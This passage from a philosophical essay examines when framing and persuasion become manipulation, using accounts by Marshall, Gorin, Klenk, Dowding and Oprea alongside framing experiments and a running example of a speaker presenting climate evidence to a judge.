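A speaker who talks about the personal reasons openly is uncivil. None of the five messages does this, but a sixth might: "You reject climate science mainly because your friends do." In Marshall's own example, someone who worries about climate change is told that she does so to stay connected to her intellectual community. Even if the remark is true, it implies that she is bad at judging evidence, and she will probably feel insulted. The speaker could try to soften the remark by admitting to the same fault. That would deceive her if the admission is insincere, and if it is sincere, the speaker admits to holding the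 opposing view for reasons unrelated to its truth and can hardly go on arguing for it in good faith. Marshall thinks that close friends who have corrected each other's mistakes for years can sometimes say such things without incivility.

Marshall finds manipulation in the remaining case, where the speaker takes the personal reasons into account without saying so. The affirming, reworded, selective and group-cue messages all do this. The group-cue message mentions the judge's values, but only to compliment her, and doesn't say that they keep her from accepting the evidence. Marshall grants that this approach is often the most effective and the most compassionate, but he thinks persuasion is prima facie objectionable manipulation if it misleads the listener and the persuader sees her as a psychological subject rather than a fellow reasoner.

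His main example is a method of door-to-door canvassing that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested. In one version, canvassers ask voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different and to compare it with what transgender people go through. In the other, they tell a story from a member of a vulnerable group. The canvassers listen without expressing disapproval and try to get voters to say something that conflicts with the prejudices they expressed earlier. The conversations usually last about ten minutes and have shifted opinions by several percentage points for several months.

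Marshall believes this kind of canvassing meets both of his conditions. The canvassers seem open-minded about the topic, but they have come to change the voter's attitude. They have also been taught that people argue less with stories than with arguments, and they don't mention this training. He compares them to puppeteers, who can usually make a puppet nod at an absurd claim as easily as at a sensible one. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that the method could probably serve conservative causes too.

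The usual defences are hard to use here. Voters agree to talk, but they don't know about the technique. Explaining it in full would mean telling them that their guard needed lowering, which would be uncivil and might stop the technique from working. Sarah Buss has argued that a little deceit can be harmless between equals, as when people falling in love feign indifference or choose the music carefully. Canvassers and voters are not equals in this sense, though two people with the same training could agree to use everything they knew on each other. Marshall does think it plausible that the violence against transgender people and undocumented immigrants justifies the canvassing, but the voters might still have some reason to resent it.

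He describes himself as "pro-persuasion" and does not conclude that people should stop arguing about politics. He suggests that they could sometimes aim lower, for instance by trying to convince a climate sceptic only that there are some reasons to worry. They could also talk without trying to change anyone's mind. The blues musician Daryl Davis began speaking to the Klan leader Roger Kelly to understand Kelly's racist views, and after years of conversation Kelly left the Klan. Neither approach is much use to a speaker who has to argue for one answer before a judge who must choose.

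### Whether the speaker has to hide the frame

Marshall's charge of manipulation depends on the claim that a speaker cannot explain the choice of frame without being uncivil. That claim is plausible for the canvassers, but whether it holds for the affirming message depends on what the explanation would be.

Suppose the judge asks why the speaker brought up nuclear power. The speaker might answer, "Many people think that if this evidence is right, heavy regulation is the only response. It isn't, and I didn't want that mistake to put you off." The speaker could have said this in the original message, and it attributes only a common factual mistake to her, which is no great insult. Or the speaker might answer, "You don't want to fall out with your friends, so I made it sound like something they could accept." That is uncivil in the way Marshall describes. If the second answer is true, a speaker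 who gives the first is deceiving her. So Marshall's argument works against speakers who are playing on the judge's loyalties, but it has much less force against those who want to correct a mistake about what the evidence implies.

Marshall could reply that real speakers are rarely so innocent, since anyone who has read Kahan will mention nuclear power partly because of the judge's loyalties. The speaker might then admit this and add that loyalties can sway everyone, including the speaker. Marshall's objection to such admissions does not apply here, because one can admit to a general weakness and still have good evidence for a particular belief. The remark might still sound condescending, because it implies that the speaker has overcome the weakness in this case and the judge has not.

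A speaker's willingness to explain cannot by itself amount to a judge's informed consent, because a judge who never asks learns no more from a candid speaker than from a secretive one. But it does make the charge that the speaker misled her less convincing. People don't normally say why they chose one example over another, and their silence misleads only someone who had reason to expect an explanation. The affirming message also involves less pretence than the canvassing does, because the speaker openly argues for a conclusion and does not pose as a neutral listener.

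Marshall's other condition draws too sharp a contrast between treating people as psychological subjects and treating them as reasoners. A doctor who waits for a patient to calm down before explaining a diagnosis is doing both. Marshall allows that teachers may create a good atmosphere in class because they understand what their students have at stake, as long as they do not use it to produce specific beliefs. That exception seems to cover Kahan's stated aim of helping people consider evidence with an open mind, but it does not cover a speaker who wants a particular verdict. Following Moti Gorin, Marshall also finds it plausible that treating someone as a mere psychological subject can be manipulative even without deception, so a speaker who is honest about the frame may still be manipulating the listener.

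Still, imagining the explanation helps separate the other messages. The speaker who wrote "2.9%" could say without embarrassment that "97%" has become a partisan slogan. The speaker who used the group cue would have to say something like "I thought you would believe it if people like you did", and the speaker who sent the selective message would have to admit leaving out the limits on emissions because the judge would have cared about them. She would probably stop trusting the speaker after hearing either of those last two explanations.

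## The case that the speaker's own reasons and aims decide

Some philosophers think a speaker's aim in choosing a frame decides whether she is manipulating her listener. On their view, the wording and its effect on the listener's reasoning cannot settle the matter alone. Gorin (2014) even argues, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, that a speaker can manipulate people using only good reasons and sound arguments.

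### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin attacks the bypass-or-subvert view with a series of imaginary cases. In one, Election, a presidential candidate needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture when he argues for his platform, though he is very sceptical about God and the truth of Scripture. Gorin uses this case against the claim that manipulation must bypass reason. The quotations work only because the voters can reason. They infer that the candidate is "like them" and take that as a reason to vote for him.

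A defender of the view can reply that the candidate subverted the voters' reasoning, since they would probably have acted differently if they had known more about him. Gorin considers what "subvert" might mean. It can't mean only stirring up panic or a compulsion, because some manipulators merely exploit a bias that is already there. It might mean preventing people from reasoning well by the standard of their own beliefs and goals. Gorin offers a counterexample in which James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, and after reflecting, Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James did nothing to stop Jacques from thinking calmly or acting on his own conclusions.

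One could still say that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living. On the widest reading, then, a manipulator stops people from doing what they have good reason to do, whatever they believe. Mills's view that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones comes close to this. But Mills also says that manipulators judge a reason by whether it works, and Gorin uses two cases to show that good reasons sometimes work best.

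In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure you will believe it, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. You had good reason to trust him, and because he left, even his plan to lie gave you no reason not to. Yet if you later read about the plot in his journal, Gorin thinks you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you the whole time.

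In Gorin's example Global Warming, a candidate named Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she made that her main issue, so she consults polling experts, adopts the most popular position on everything else, argues persuasively for those positions and wins. Most of her voters oppose the emissions policies she then pursues. Gorin thinks she manipulated the people who voted for her platform, even though he stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so these voters did what they had good reason to do and did it for those reasons.

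Both cases involve a hidden purpose and an indifference to reasons, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them manipulative. If Green had announced that she cared only about emissions and that she had taken the rest of her platform from the polls, her campaign would look more like an ordinary political bargain. Still, the cases seem to refute the bypass-or-subvert view, so a speaker cannot answer a charge of manipulation just by pointing out that the argument was sound.

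### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin later defined manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A stopped clock is right twice a day without tracking the time. Similarly, the schemer in Trust Me gives good advice only because it wins trust, so the advice doesn't track reasons. Renzo's manipulator intends the target to reason badly, whereas Gorin's may be happy for her to reason well, as long as she believes or does what he wants. Neither account settles which reasons an influence has to track, which is a difficulty for both.

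Gorin doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He describes a doctor who frames a choice so that a severely depressed patient will make the decision that fits her own considered judgement. He thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing wrong, because she isn't responsive enough to reasons at the time and has good reason to make that decision. A speaker might say the same about the judge in the climate example, who can't weigh the evidence fairly while it threatens her loyalties. But most people protect their identities at some point, so an exception for her might cover almost any listener in a political argument.

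In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk takes the related view that manipulation is negligent influence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. His test is whether the speaker would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the listener. One of his examples is a politician who finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, although she doesn't care about it at all. She would presumably have used something other than good arguments if it had worked better on those voters.

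Klenk's account applies only to the speaker's choice of means, unlike an account that requires speakers to care whether the outcome is reasonable for the listener. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine doesn't have to care about the goals of everyone who walks past. This makes the view less demanding for advocates, who usually want to win but can still want to do so by showing people good reasons.

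Klenk also understands revealing reasons broadly, so that a picture or a display of emotion can count, as long as it makes people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognise those reasons. On this view, the remark about nuclear power could be legitimate, even though it isn't evidence about the atmosphere, if the speaker chose it to help the judge look at the evidence.

Klenk is unsure whether one of his own examples is manipulation. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and to his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office. Klenk's account seems to imply that this is manipulation, because donkeys don't help Bart recognise any good reason to vote for Biden. He may hesitate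 because Kelly's conclusion is right and Bart could not have reached it from evidence he trusts. A speaker who faces a judge with strong loyalties is in roughly the same position as Kelly.

Klenk adds a second condition, that the method would in fact have revealed reasons, and counts a speaker who fails either condition as a manipulator. Taken literally, this means a speaker who chose the nuclear remark with great care would still be manipulating the judge if the remark only distracted her, and it seems odd to call such a careful speaker negligent.

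### Dowding's conditions and the problem of conjecture

In *Power and persuasion* (2015), the political scientist Keith Dowding gives two conditions for persuasion that is free of manipulation. The common-reason condition requires persuaders to offer reasons that also move them. The other condition requires them to aim to find the truth together with the listener, or at least to reach agreement about it. Such persuaders don't deliberately hide considerations on the other side, and they are willing to change their own minds. Dowding reasons that if the same reason leads both people to the same belief, neither has manipulated the other. The candidate in Election fails the common-reason condition because Scripture doesn't move him.

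Dowding admits that the conditions are strict and that perhaps no real conversation fully meets them. He offers them as a standard for judging how manipulative a conversation is. They are especially hard to apply outside conversation, since a minister addressing the whole country can't really find out the truth together with millions of people.

Whitfield objected that the common-reason condition forbids reasoning from conjecture. March argued from the Qur'an and Sanders from the Gospel of Matthew, though neither was arguing from his own faith. Schwartzman condemns insincerity in officials but defends conjecture, so it would be surprising if conjecture were always manipulative. Whitfield also asked what speakers should do when they have many reasons for a belief and expect the listener to share only some of them. Speakers who may present any of the shared reasons can still choose strategically,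 but few people will have time to listen if speakers must present everything.

Dowding could reply that he meant his conditions to be sufficient but not necessary for honest persuasion, so a speaker who breaks them is not automatically a manipulator. But then we couldn't use them to judge whether March or Sanders was a manipulator.

### Suitable reasons and honest testimony

Dowding later revised the conditions with the philosopher Alexandra Oprea. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, offer two that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for influence to be non-manipulative:

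- **Suitable Reasons:** the reasons that the speaker gives the listener for accepting a proposition are also suitable reasons for the speaker to accept it, even if the speaker has other reasons not to.
- **Testimonial Honesty:** the speaker must intend "to provide relevant and truthful information" and must not intend to hide information that is pertinent to the speaker's intentions.

A reason is suitable if the speaker thinks it supports the proposition. It need not be decisive or the speaker's most important reason, and it may depend on substantial background assumptions. This largely answers Whitfield's question about speakers with many reasons. They can present a few, as long as they use common sense about what the listener needs to know and don't hide anything relevant.

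Dowding and Oprea define a reason broadly as anything the listener could take to cause, explain or justify a belief or choice, because people often don't know what moves them. They cite a study in which Californians received one of several notices encouraging them to save energy. The most effective notice was the one saying that most of their neighbours were already doing so, yet people rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason. Under this definition, a speaker can't avoid the Suitable Reasons condition by saying that a remark was only meant to create a mood.

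In the case of James and Jacques, James fails to meet the condition. He may sincerely think that his arguments are good reasons to disbelieve in God, but he uses them to bring about suicide, and he doesn't think they are good reasons for that. A company that sells junk food as nutritious fails to meet the other condition. Good nutrition would be a suitable reason to buy the food, but the company knows the claim is false.

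Dowding and Oprea permit conjecture, and they illustrate it with a teetotaller who convinces a friend that it is morally better to buy beer from a local microbrewery than from a large manufacturer. He will never act on this reason himself, but he considers it a suitable one. He has no general duty to mention that he doesn't drink, though hiding it could be manipulative if it were particularly relevant. Pretending to drink would also be manipulative.

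This example is easier than the ones that interested Rawls, because the teetotaller accepts his own premise about local breweries, while March doesn't share the belief he argues from. March can still meet both conditions if he claims only that the Islamic tradition supports loyalty to a state that protects its Muslim residents, since he believes that and thinks the texts are good evidence for it. If he asserted the Qur'an's authority as a premise of his own, he would be stating something he doesn't believe, as the food company does. The revised conditions therefore seem to allow conjecture mainly in the conditional form that Wong defended. They are still more lenient than Rawls's, since they don't always require speakers to say that they reject the listener's premises.

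People who give advice on someone else's behalf have more freedom. A financial adviser may think fossil fuels are the most lucrative investment and still leave them out of her suggestions to a client with environmental concerns. Dowding and Oprea don't regard this as manipulation, because she is acting as the client's representative, with the client's known interests in mind.

They also think manipulation comes in degrees, increasing as a speaker departs further from the two conditions. They compare mild cases to white lies and allow that even severe manipulation might sometimes be justified. For influence that gives people no evident reasons, such as the arrangement of food in a shop, they propose asking how embarrassed the influencer would be to explain it honestly. A cafeteria manager could happily admit to putting healthy food at eye level to encourage healthy eating, but a supermarket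 manager would be less happy to tell customers that the eye-level shelves went to the highest bidders. One can also ask whether the people influenced would feel manipulated if they heard the explanation.

Embarrassment is an unreliable measure, because a propagandist may be proud of his work. Dowding and Oprea mention a similar complaint about the proposal that governments adopt only policies they would be willing to defend in public: some governments seem comfortable defending extremely manipulative ones. The audience's reaction is probably a better guide.

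### Three speakers

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each send the judge the affirming message, and all three accept the climate evidence. Anna values free enterprise as much as the judge does and says she was glad to learn that nuclear power and private innovation could help. Ben doesn't mind whether companies or governments cut emissions. He says so, and explains that he mentions nuclear power because the judge may care about free enterprise. Carl is as indifferent as Ben but writes "as a fellow believer in free enterprise".

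Carl's message is manipulative on all these accounts. He resembles the candidate in Election, and his lie about his values breaks the Testimonial Honesty condition. He would also fail Klenk's test, assuming he chose the pretence because it works and would have kept it even if it did not help the judge see the evidence.

Ben fails Dowding's original common-reason condition, because the benefits to free enterprise don't move him. He can meet the revised conditions, since he honestly believes that people who value free enterprise have a reason to welcome nuclear power, and he hides nothing. Gorin and Klenk would assess him by whether he mentioned nuclear power to help the judge see the evidence or just to get her agreement, not by whether he shares her values.

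Anna seems the safest of the three because she shares the judge's values and so can't be accused of pretence, but she could still be manipulating the judge. Neither her values nor the judge's are a reason to believe that humans are warming the planet. If Anna mentions nuclear power to show that accepting the science doesn't commit anyone to regulation alone, she is giving a suitable reason for a true conclusion. If she hopes the judge will accept the science because the judge likes the solution, she is using a good reason for one thing to bring about another that it doesn't support. James did something similar, though with a much worse aim.

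The group-cue message is harder to defend, even when it comes from Anna. Dowding and Oprea discuss a letter that truthfully told British taxpayers that nine out of ten people pay on time. It raised the payment rate by 4.5%. They think the letter was plausibly not manipulative, provided the official responsible considered other people's behaviour a suitable reason to pay. He might well have, since it seems fair to do one's share when others are doing theirs. But other free-enterprise supporters' beliefs about the climate are hardly a reason to share those beliefs, and someone who understands the science is unlikely to think they are.

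### The same words from different speakers

The main objection to all these accounts is that they imply identical words could be manipulative from one speaker and innocent from another. Suppose neither Anna nor Carl mentions their own values, so their messages match word for word. Anna wants the judge to weigh the evidence, while Carl would have written anything that would persuade her. The judge reads the same true statements and reasons about them in the same way, so it is hard to see what Carl has done to her that Anna has not.

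One reply is that intentions make this kind of difference elsewhere. An insincere promise can use the same words as a sincere one. The man who pushed his rival out of the subway car would have done nothing wrong if the train had lurched and caused the same collision. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech with no regard for the truth. Someone who bullshits and happens to say something true is still bullshitting.

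Another difference is that Anna would have changed her message if she had found that the evidence was weak or that the remark about nuclear power was distracting the judge. Carl would not have, so a judge who relied on him regularly would be misled whenever he wanted her to be. The judge therefore has a reason to care which of them she is dealing with, even when both say the same thing.

But on that day she has the same evidence from both, and Carl's motives don't make her belief any less justified. Dowding and Oprea's approach is compatible with this, because they judge whether a message is manipulative by looking at the speaker, and how wrong it is by looking at the listener. They expect listeners to disagree about how wrong it is, since some care more about their autonomy and others more about their welfare. A judge could therefore think that Carl manipulated her and not mind very much.

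This view is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe a speaker's motives directly. Dowding and Oprea suggest looking at conduct. They cite Fox News commentators who attacked vaccine mandates while the company required its unvaccinated employees to take daily Covid tests. They take this as a sign that the commentators didn't believe their own arguments, but grant that a final verdict would need more information. The inference is weak, because the commentators may have disagreed with their employer. Klenk's test may be easier to apply, since one can study whether a speaker's choice of method changes when the method stops revealing reasons. That doesn't require knowing what the speaker believes, which helps if the speaker is an AI system and it is unclear whether it can hold a reason at all.

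Accounts based on motives can also be too lenient toward people who reason badly. Dowding and Oprea imagine someone who recommends vaccination against Covid because none of her vaccinated friends has tested positive. That is poor evidence, but she isn't manipulating anyone if she takes it to be a reason. Likewise, people who sincerely pass on misinformation are not manipulators, although whoever invented it may be. On such an account, a speaker could send the group-cue message innocently if she thought the views of other enterprise-lovers were evidence about the climate and believed that most of them accepted the science. A better-informed speaker could not, even though both would give the judge the same bad reason.

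## Whether the frame gives the listener a reason: equivalence, emphasis and the kind of claim

A speaker's motives are hard to observe, so it would be convenient to judge a frame by the message alone. One proposal is that emphasis framing is legitimate and equivalence framing is manipulative. Emphasising a consideration gives the listener something to weigh, and she may decide that it matters. Restating the same fact in other words gives her nothing new, so if she changes her mind, she seems to have done so for no reason. By this test, the affirming message is legitimate and the reworded one is manipulative. The selective message also seems to pass, which suggests a problem with the test.

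### Why a reversal looks like an error

In the disease problem, one programme saves 200 of the 600 people for certain, and the other is a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the certain programme and a bolder person the gamble. A preference that depends on the description is harder to defend, yet 72% of participants chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and only 22% did when they read about deaths.

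In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) say that a rational person's preference between two options should not reverse when only the frame changes. They compare frames to visual perspectives, since moving can change which of two objects looks larger but not their actual sizes.

Druckman explains why such reversals would be a problem for a democracy. Voters might support an economic programme when they hear that it will produce 95% employment, but oppose it when they hear that it will leave 5% unemployed. They can't be giving one outcome more weight than the other, because the two outcomes are the same. An official who wants to do what the public prefers therefore can't tell what that is. The wording of survey questions can create the same problem. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech,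 but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

Since no fact favours one wording over the other, speakers can pick whichever gets the answer they want. In Gorin's example Futile Treatment, Ms Jackson is ninety and very ill, and Dr Rasmussin expects her to live for six months at most. One of her lesser ailments is curable, but the treatment is expensive and would use up scarce resources that could help someone younger or healthier. She wants it anyway, because she believes that no attempt to improve her health or extend her life is futile. The doctor has already decided not to provide it, and he doesn't want to hurt her by saying why. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, when he could just as truthfully have said that 90% do, and she decides that it is too risky.

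Gorin thinks Rasmussin manipulated the woman by exploiting a bias she already had. She valued medical treatment enough that insisting on it would have been rational, but she gave it up because of how he presented a figure, not because of the figure itself.

The case doesn't test equivalence framing alone, because Rasmussin also lets her believe that the decision is hers. But even if he would have treated her had she still wanted it, he would have turned her against a treatment she had good reason to want, given her own values. The proposal seems right to condemn him for that.

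### What the choice of wording tells the listener

That explanation of what Rasmussin did wrong assumes that both wordings would have given Ms Jackson the same information. Sher and McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) challenges assumptions of this kind. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other, without being "information equivalent". They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker picked. Sher and McKenzie argue that framing effects have their usual implications for rationality only when the frames are information equivalent.

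Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, illustrate the idea with a baseball team. Analysts tend to talk about how often a team wins when it is playing well and how often it loses when it is playing badly. Someone who hears about the losses can therefore infer that the team is doing poorly by some standard, even if she could easily work out the proportion of wins. In Brugman's political example, a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that a third don't, may be revealing that she supports it too.

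The same reasoning may explain why people rate ground beef more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that "75% lean" suggests beef is usually less lean than that, while "25% fat" suggests it is usually less fatty. A shopper who draws that inference is using information from the label. On two other explanations, the effect is a bias, because neither a word's associations nor the order of someone's thoughts affects the quality of the meat. The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. The other, which Leong (2017) describes, is that people who read "lean" first retrieve favourable evidence and so retrieve more of it overall.

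Sahn and colleagues accept that people who reason like this are rational in one sense, but say the effect still violates invariance, because the two labels imply different things about ordinary beef that can't both be true. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that any particular shopper has made a mistake, since each sees one label and draws a sensible conclusion from it. If the conclusion is false, the fault probably lies with whoever chose the label without regard to the usual pattern, which in an experiment is the researcher.

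The disease problem may not be a pure case of equivalence either. The sentence "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and readers have to infer that they will all die. Druckman also reports that the framing effect appeared when researchers introduced the problem as "medical research" but not when they called it "statistical research". Perhaps people look for hints in a doctor's choice of words but not in a statistics exercise, or they may calculate more carefully when they think someone is testing their arithmetic. Framing effects of this kind are less common than their fame suggests, and the disease problem produces one of the largest on record. The effects tend to weaken when people hold strong views, take a moment to think about the decision or have to give a rationale for it.

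If listeners treat wording as a hint, speakers can mislead them with it. Ms Jackson might reasonably suppose that a doctor who mentions the deaths thinks the treatment is too dangerous for her. Rasmussin does think she shouldn't have it, but because of her short life expectancy and the needs of other patients. On this reading, she reasoned properly from a misleading hint. Rasmussin is no less at fault, but his offence is now close to deception, and other speakers who use equivalence framing need not be guilty of it. A surgeon who mentions the death rate because she considers an operation risky gives her patient an honest signal.

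The reworded message may also mislead, because "2.9%" can suggest that dissent among scientists is unusually high. Writing that "all but 2.9%" of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming would correctly suggest that the dissent is small, while still avoiding the "97%" slogan.

Often neither frame suggests anything false, and no single reaction is correct. In January 2020, Sahn and colleagues gave a representative sample of 3,510 American adults information about one of four subjects: access to hospitals, high school graduation, drinking water, or debris in fish sold at market. They chose subjects on which research had found that about 80% of outcomes were good and 20% bad. For instance, some people read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, and others read that 20% live too far away.

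People who read the negative version were angrier by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. Their worry and their rating of the problem's seriousness were each higher by just under half a point. They also gave government action higher priority, by 0.28 points, but when the researchers looked at each subject separately, this difference was clear only for debris in fish. Other participants read about a policy that would either raise the good figure from 80% to 90% or lower the bad one from 20% to 10%. The wording made no detectable difference to their support for the policy on any of the four subjects.

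Sahn and colleagues suggest that people may have thought harder about the policies, or drawn on opinions they already had about government, but they didn't have enough data to tell which. The policy descriptions were also long, and the framed figures came at the end, when some readers may have stopped paying attention. Everyone read a framed figure before answering the questions, so we can't tell whether the negative wording raised concern or the positive wording lowered it.

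It would be harsh to call a campaigner manipulative for saying that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital. There is no correct amount of anger about this, and if she thinks the number is too high, her wording conveys her opinion accurately. Beliefs about plain facts are different. Sahn and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig in which people were much more likely to believe that police had not cleared 30% of rape cases than that they had cleared 70%. Anyone who accepts one of those statements should accept the other, so a speaker who picks the negative version because people find it more believable exploits a mistake.

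### What emphasis does to an attitude

Researchers often model an attitude as a weighted sum. Each consideration has a value, which is how strongly it counts for or against something, and a weight, which is how important the person takes it to be. The attitude is the total of each value multiplied by its weight:

attitude = (value₁ × weight₁) + (value₂ × weight₂) + …

Suppose a resident is deciding whether the Ku Klux Klan should be allowed to rally in her town. Free speech counts in favour, with a value of +4, and public safety counts against, with a value of −3.

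| Weight on free speech | Weight on safety | Calculation | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 − 0.9 | +1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 − 2.1 | −0.9 |

If she gives free speech and safety equal weight, she is mildly in favour of the rally. A newspaper may make her firmly in favour by presenting it as a matter of free speech, or turn her against it by presenting it as a matter of safety. Her opinion of free speech and her estimate of the danger stay the same, but she switches sides when the weight she gives free speech falls below three-sevenths.

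The model helps distinguish framing from ordinary persuasion. Someone who convinces the resident that the police can keep the rally peaceful changes the value she gives the rally on safety, perhaps from −3 to −1. Someone who keeps talking about safety without telling her anything new changes only the weight she gives it. Druckman thinks this change in weight can still be reasonable, because she may have concluded that safety matters more than free speech in this case. An official could act on that preference.

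But she may not have concluded anything. Many political scientists assumed that a frame works by making certain ideas easier to bring to mind, so that people base their opinions on whatever they have heard about most recently or most often. If so, people would have almost no defence against emphasis framing. The assumption came largely from experiments like one that Tory Higgins and colleagues published in 1977. Participants memorised either flattering words, such as "adventurous", or unflattering ones, such as "reckless". In what seemed to be a separate study, they then read about a man who had driven in a demolition derby. Those who had memorised the flattering words tended to view his behaviour more favourably.

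Druckman points out that political framing works differently. Nobody in the experiment was discussing an issue or suggesting what mattered about it. When Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and their colleagues studied actual frames, they found no evidence that the frames worked by making ideas easier to recall. Participants seemed to think consciously about how important each consideration was. People also reject frames they disagree with. Kimberly Gross had some people read an article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Readers without racial prejudice resisted the article and became more liberal about race and welfare, perhaps because it prompted them to think of counterarguments.

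A change of emphasis can give people a reason without anyone arguing for it. An old survey asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it. Only 36% agreed, but support rose to 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. The earlier question brought fairness to mind, and fairness is relevant to how a country should treat foreign reporters, so it would be odd to say that the survey manipulated people by making them consider it.

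In politics, a listener usually hears more than one side. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) reports experiments with adults and college students on how competition affects framing, using the issues of urban growth management and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition altered the influence of frames without eliminating it. A campaign therefore can't easily win by repeating a weak frame. But a strong frame doesn't necessarily give the listener a good reason. In this kind of research, a strong frame is one that people find persuasive, and they may find it persuasive because it appeals to a prejudice.

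Emphasis framing can therefore be manipulative. A speaker who knows that the police expect a quiet afternoon can still talk only about violence, and the resident will probably give safety more weight than it deserves. The selective message misleads the judge in a related way. Some equivalence framing is also honest, so the proposal fails for both kinds of framing. The categories can also be hard to apply. Researchers have treated questions about aid to "poor people" and aid to "people on welfare" as equivalent, but Druckman objects that many poor people are not on welfare.

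The proposal is right that it matters whether a frame gives the listener a reason. But a consideration can be a good reason to support a policy without being a reason to believe a fact.

### Values as premises and values as obstacles

The resident's question about the rally is a practical one about what the town should do, so how much she cares about free speech is part of what makes an answer right for her. The question in the climate example is factual. Whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming doesn't depend on what the judge cares about.

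Suppose a speaker wants to convince the same judge that the government should adopt a carbon tax, which charges companies for the carbon dioxide they emit. He might say that a tax leaves companies free to find the cheapest way to cut emissions, whereas detailed regulations tell them what to do. If that is correct, anyone who values free enterprise has a reason to prefer the tax to regulation. In the weighted sum, say the judge gives +3 to reducing climate damage and −4 to interfering with business, each with a weight of 0.5, for a total of −0.5. If the speaker persuades her that a tax interferes less than she thought, the −4 might become −2 and the total +0.5. Her values serve as premises in the argument, and she can check it by asking whether a tax does leave companies that free. Moral reframing usually has this form, so evidence that it works on policies doesn't show that it would work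 on facts.

No similar argument leads from free enterprise to a conclusion about the atmosphere. Information is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to be true when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge starts at even odds that humans are the main cause of the warming, and that the count of research abstracts is nine times as likely if they are. She should then move to odds of nine to one, or 90%. Nuclear power would be a low-emission source of electricity whether or not humans were warming the planet, so learning about it should leave her odds unchanged.

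The remark may still affect how she weighs the count. Suppose her fear of regulation leads her to treat the count as only one and a half times as likely if humans are responsible, so that she stops at 60%. If the remark calms her and she then gives the count its proper weight, she will move to 90%, which the count fully justifies. But if she is so pleased about nuclear power that she goes on to 97%, she has no evidence for the last seven points. On the warming claim, an affirming frame can only change how she receives the evidence. So defenders of affirmation are right that it gives the listener a reason when the claim is about policy, but for the warming claim they can argue only that it removes an obstacle.

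The distinction also helps explain why group cues seem more acceptable in some settings than others. Druckman gave students the disease problem with political party names in place of "Program A" and "Program B". Without the names, 68% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 24% when they read about deaths. When the certain programme belonged to the student's own party, the figures were 74% and 59%. When it belonged to the opposing party, they were 29% and 18%. Party names greatly reduced the effect of the wording but had a large effect of their own.

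Druckman notes that party names may carry relevant information, though relying on them could also expose people to manipulation by party leaders. Choosing between the programmes is a practical matter, and a student who shares her party's priorities has some reason to expect its choice to suit her. The group-cue message encourages the judge to use the same shortcut on a question that shared priorities don't help answer.

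A person's identity can include factual beliefs as well as values. Some religious believers, for example, think that God would not let human beings alter the climate, which, if true, would be evidence against the scientists. A speaker could reply from within the same religion that God lets people do a great deal of damage. This would be reasoning from conjecture about a factual claim, and it would give such a believer a reason to reconsider. A speaker could not say anything comparable to the judge about free enterprise.

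Some claims are partly factual and partly practical. In the experiment on nuclear power and antipollution measures, people considered both whether humans cause warming and whether it is dangerous. How much harm counts as dangerous is partly a question of values. The amount of harm also depends on what people do about warming, so nuclear power is relevant. But if nuclear power is a good way to cut emissions, that is a reason to think warming is less dangerous, and people who become more willing to call warming dangerous after reading about reactors are not responding to that reason. Arguments about policy also contain factual questions, such as whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions, and the answers don't depend on how anyone feels about markets.

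The best objection to drawing the line so firmly is that people have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that does depend on what they value. A parent whose child has a severe nut allergy will want to be surer than most people that a cake is safe. Similarly, suppose the judge's verdict will lead directly to new laws. If she thinks the only possible response is heavy regulation, she might want to be 95% sure before finding that humans are responsible. If there are cheaper responses that she would mind less, 85% might be enough. If she is 90% sure, the remark about nuclear power could then give her a good reason to change her verdict without changing how likely she thinks the claim is.

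This argument justifies changing what she does with her estimate, but not changing the estimate itself. It also applies only if her verdict has those consequences. If she only has to say which answer is more likely to be true, neither the cost of regulation nor learning that it could be lower gives her a reason to answer differently.

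## Whether affirmation makes people judge evidence better or only agree more

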